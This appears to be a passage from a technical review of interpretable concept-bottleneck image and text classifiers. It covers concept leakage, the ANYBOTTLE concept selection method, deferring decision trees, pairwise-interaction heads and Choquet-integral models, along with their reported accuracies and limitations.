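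An explanation that uses few concepts can still be uninformative. Antonio De Santis and colleagues tested an existing method that assigns each concept to certain classes and then marks it as present only in images of those classes. With random words as concepts, the method came close to black-box accuracy while using only one or two concepts per decision. A concept marked only in images of crows is nearly equivalent to the label "crow", whatever the concept is called. When they annotated every image for every concept, accuracy dropped substantially with both real concepts and random words. In their own models, real concepts were more accurate than random words when decisions used three to five concepts, but the advantage disappeared at about ten. Random words were far more accurate than chance regardless of how many concepts each decision used.

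Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, also keep the head linear and look for a small set of concepts that suits it. They begin with thousands of unnamed features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal values as a few active features from a large dictionary. They choose which features to keep by comparing the linear head with a black-box teacher, which for images is a two-layer MLP on the same frozen network. In each round they find the images on which the head differs most from the teacher, look at the parts of those images that the teacher uses and the current concepts miss, and add the feature that explains most of the remaining difference. They name the features only after choosing them.

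On six image tasks, the linear head was 0.4 points less accurate than its teacher on average, with 145 concepts. It was within two points of the teacher on skin lesions and dog breeds, and more accurate than the teacher at classifying 102 kinds of flower. On news articles, a linear head with about 94 concepts reached 90.4% accuracy, the same as one that used more than 31,000 features. The teacher for these tasks is an MLP, so the results suggest that a linear head on the right concepts can often match a nonlinear head on the raw features.

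Most of these bottlenecks still exceed 32 concepts. On three of the image tasks, 27 or fewer were enough to reach 90% of the model's own full accuracy, but the skin lesion task needed 135 to reach 90% and more than twice as many to reach 98%. Individual decisions can use fewer concepts, because Stammer and colleagues train the head to work with any number of them, taken in the order they were chosen, so the model can stop as soon as it is confident. It needed two concepts to pass 90% confidence for a photograph of a gorilla and three for a boxer dog, but 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear.

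They warn that the method copies its teacher, so if the teacher relies on a spurious pattern, the linear head will too. They hope a person can spot such a pattern more easily among a few dozen concepts than among thousands. Someone still has to check the automatically generated concept names, and the concepts are graded values, so leakage is still possible. On-or-off concepts also work, but it usually takes more of them to reach the same accuracy.

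### A decision tree that passes on the hard images

Better concepts don't help when the rule contains interactions that no weighted sum can express. A decision tree can express them, and a person can follow one path through it. Schwartz and colleagues replace the label head for the birds with a tree over the 112 concepts, each rounded to yes or no. At every branching point, the tree tests whether one concept is present. After at most eight tests, the photograph reaches a leaf, which either gives a species or defers, passing the photograph to a black box that works directly on the pixels.

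They first grow the tree with CART, a standard algorithm, and then decide for each leaf whether it should defer. A leaf defers if

black-box errors + λ × (number of photographs in the leaf) < errors from naming the most common species,

where λ is the price of giving up an explanation. Suppose 20 training photographs reach a leaf and 12 of them show the same species. Naming that species gives eight errors. If the black box makes four errors on these photographs, the leaf defers whenever 4 + 20λ is less than 8, which means whenever λ is below 0.2. A higher price makes the model explain more photographs and usually get more of them wrong.

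When the tree decides 57% of the photographs itself, the combined model is as accurate as a concept bottleneck model with the two-layer head. For those photographs, the tree's path is a complete explanation that uses at most eight concepts. The path is also a sufficient reason for the prediction, and finding it takes no search.

This doesn't mean that a tree is as accurate as an MLP head, because the total includes the accuracy of Inception v3, an image network with 22.2 million parameters that classifies the other 43% of the photographs. Without that network, the tree would have to name a species on the leaves where the network had done clearly better on the training photographs. The comparison also puts the tree at a disadvantage, because it received only rounded scores, while the two-layer head received soft scores, which can carry extra information.

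A tree this shallow is sensitive to mistakes in the concepts. It needs at least eight yes-or-no questions to separate 200 species, since seven can separate at most 128, and one wrong answer can send a bird to the wrong leaf. In the experiments with linear and MLP heads on the same concepts, the encoder got about 4.8% of the bird concepts wrong. If mistakes were independent and equally common for every concept, all eight answers would be right only 0.952⁸ ≈ 67% of the time. A tree can do better by asking about concepts the encoder predicts reliably. A linear head adds up all 112 concepts, so the correct ones can outweigh a mistake, but a reader has 112 terms to follow instead of eight.

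For the deferred photographs, the hybrid is less interpretable than the MLP head it replaces, because an MLP head on hard concepts predicts from named inputs. When the tree defers, the concepts explain why the photograph went to the black box but not why the black box chose a particular species. Correcting a concept changes the predicted species only if it moves the photograph to another leaf. A developer could instead let the leaves defer to an MLP head on the same hard concepts. The named concepts would then determine every prediction, but the accuracy ceiling for hard concepts would apply again.

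CART also has trouble with the interactions that make people want a nonlinear head, because it chooses one question at a time, picking the concept that best separates the labels. In XOR with four equally common combinations, asking about either concept leaves both branches evenly split between the labels, so CART scores it no higher than an irrelevant concept. Yet a tree with two levels of questions computes XOR exactly. Schwartz and colleagues also tested an exact search over whole trees, which found better trees than CART on three artificial problems of this kind.

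However, exact search ran out of memory on the two largest of their 20 datasets. One of these has 8,124 examples and 112 yes-or-no features, the same as the number of bird concepts. On the 15 ordinary datasets that remained, the more elaborate methods did better than converting a CART tree by at most 0.6 points on average. Schwartz and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models only on the birds, where the species can be read from a fixed list of concepts, and say the approach needs systematic study on more tasks.

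### Heads with pairwise terms

Another way to make interactions readable is to allow them only between two concepts at a time. The score for a label is then

b + Σ wᵢcᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼcᵢcⱼ,

where the second sum runs over all pairs. With hard concepts, the effect of switching on concept i is wᵢ plus the weights wᵢⱼ of the concepts j that are present. A reader can therefore see which other concepts strengthen, weaken or reverse it.

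The drawback is that the number of weights grows with the square of the number of concepts. The table counts the weights for one label, excluding the constant.

| Concepts | Linear | With all pairs | With all interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 |
| 32 | 32 | 528 | 4.3 billion |
| 112 | 112 | 6,328 | 5.2 × 10³³ |

A person could study the 55 weights of a pairwise head for the ten knee findings, but a pairwise head for the 200 bird species would need about 1.27 million, twenty times as many as the two-layer head. The bird head would be readable only if nearly all of its weights were zero after training. A pairwise head also can't express a rule that depends on three concepts together, such as whether an odd number of three findings are present.

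Bénard and colleagues use a related decomposition, which writes a function as a sum of terms for single variables, pairs and larger groups, to turn an ensemble of decision trees into a sparse head. *CHOQOLATE* builds pairwise terms into the model from the start. It uses Choquet integrals, a tool from decision theory for combining several criteria into one score. For concept scores u₁ to u_M between 0 and 1, the score is

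Σ aⱼuⱼ + Σ [bⱼₗ min(uⱼ, uₗ) + cⱼₗ max(uⱼ, uₗ)],

where the second sum runs over all pairs, no weight is negative, and all the weights add up to 1. The minimum is high only if both concepts are present, so it works as "and". The maximum is high if either one is, so it works as "or".

The model has two layers of these integrals. The first combines the concepts into a few nodes, and the second combines the nodes into label scores. In the earlier example, a knee is "severe" when the joint space is narrow and at least one of two bone spurs is present. One node can hold the narrowing score and another the maximum of the two spur scores, and the label score is the minimum of the two nodes. If the narrowing score is 0.9 and the spur scores are 0.2 and 0.7, the label score is min(0.9, 0.7) = 0.7, and a person can check each step.

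A trained model is much harder to read than this example. A node over M concepts has M² weights. On the birds, where the model uses 226 concepts, that is 51,076 for each of eight nodes, and with the second layer the total is about 421,000. Training pushes most of these towards zero, and users see only a summary, a word cloud for each node in which the size of a concept's name shows its Shapley value:

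aⱼ + ½ Σ (bⱼₗ + cⱼₗ).

This is easy to compute exactly, but it adds the "and" weights to the "or" weights, which hides the difference between them. For example, suppose three nodes over the same two concepts compute the minimum, the maximum and the average. Each concept has a Shapley value of one half in all three nodes, so the word clouds are identical. But when only one concept is present, the nodes output 0, 1 and 0.5. A user has to go back to the pair weights to find out which rule a node follows.

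Because no weight is negative, a label's score can never fall when a concept appears. A single label's score therefore can't compute XOR or count a concept as evidence against that label. The absence of a concept can still influence the prediction, because the prediction depends on how the labels' scores compare. If one label scores max(a, b) and another scores min(a, b), the first scores higher only when exactly one of the two concepts is present. The explanation for that label would show two positive contributions, but not that the absence of one concept decided the prediction. *CHOQOLATE* acknowledges this limitation with the example of a model that predicts "car" because no ears are visible.

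The developers compared the model with four other interpretable methods, all limited to eight internal units. It ranked first on architectural styles (four classes) and types of location (six classes), and second on a three-class task with cats, dogs and cars. On the 200 bird species it reached only 34.2%, and the best competing method 35.8%, so eight units are probably too few for any of them. None of the competitors was an ordinary MLP head on the same concepts, so the results don't show whether the "and" and "or" terms can replace one.
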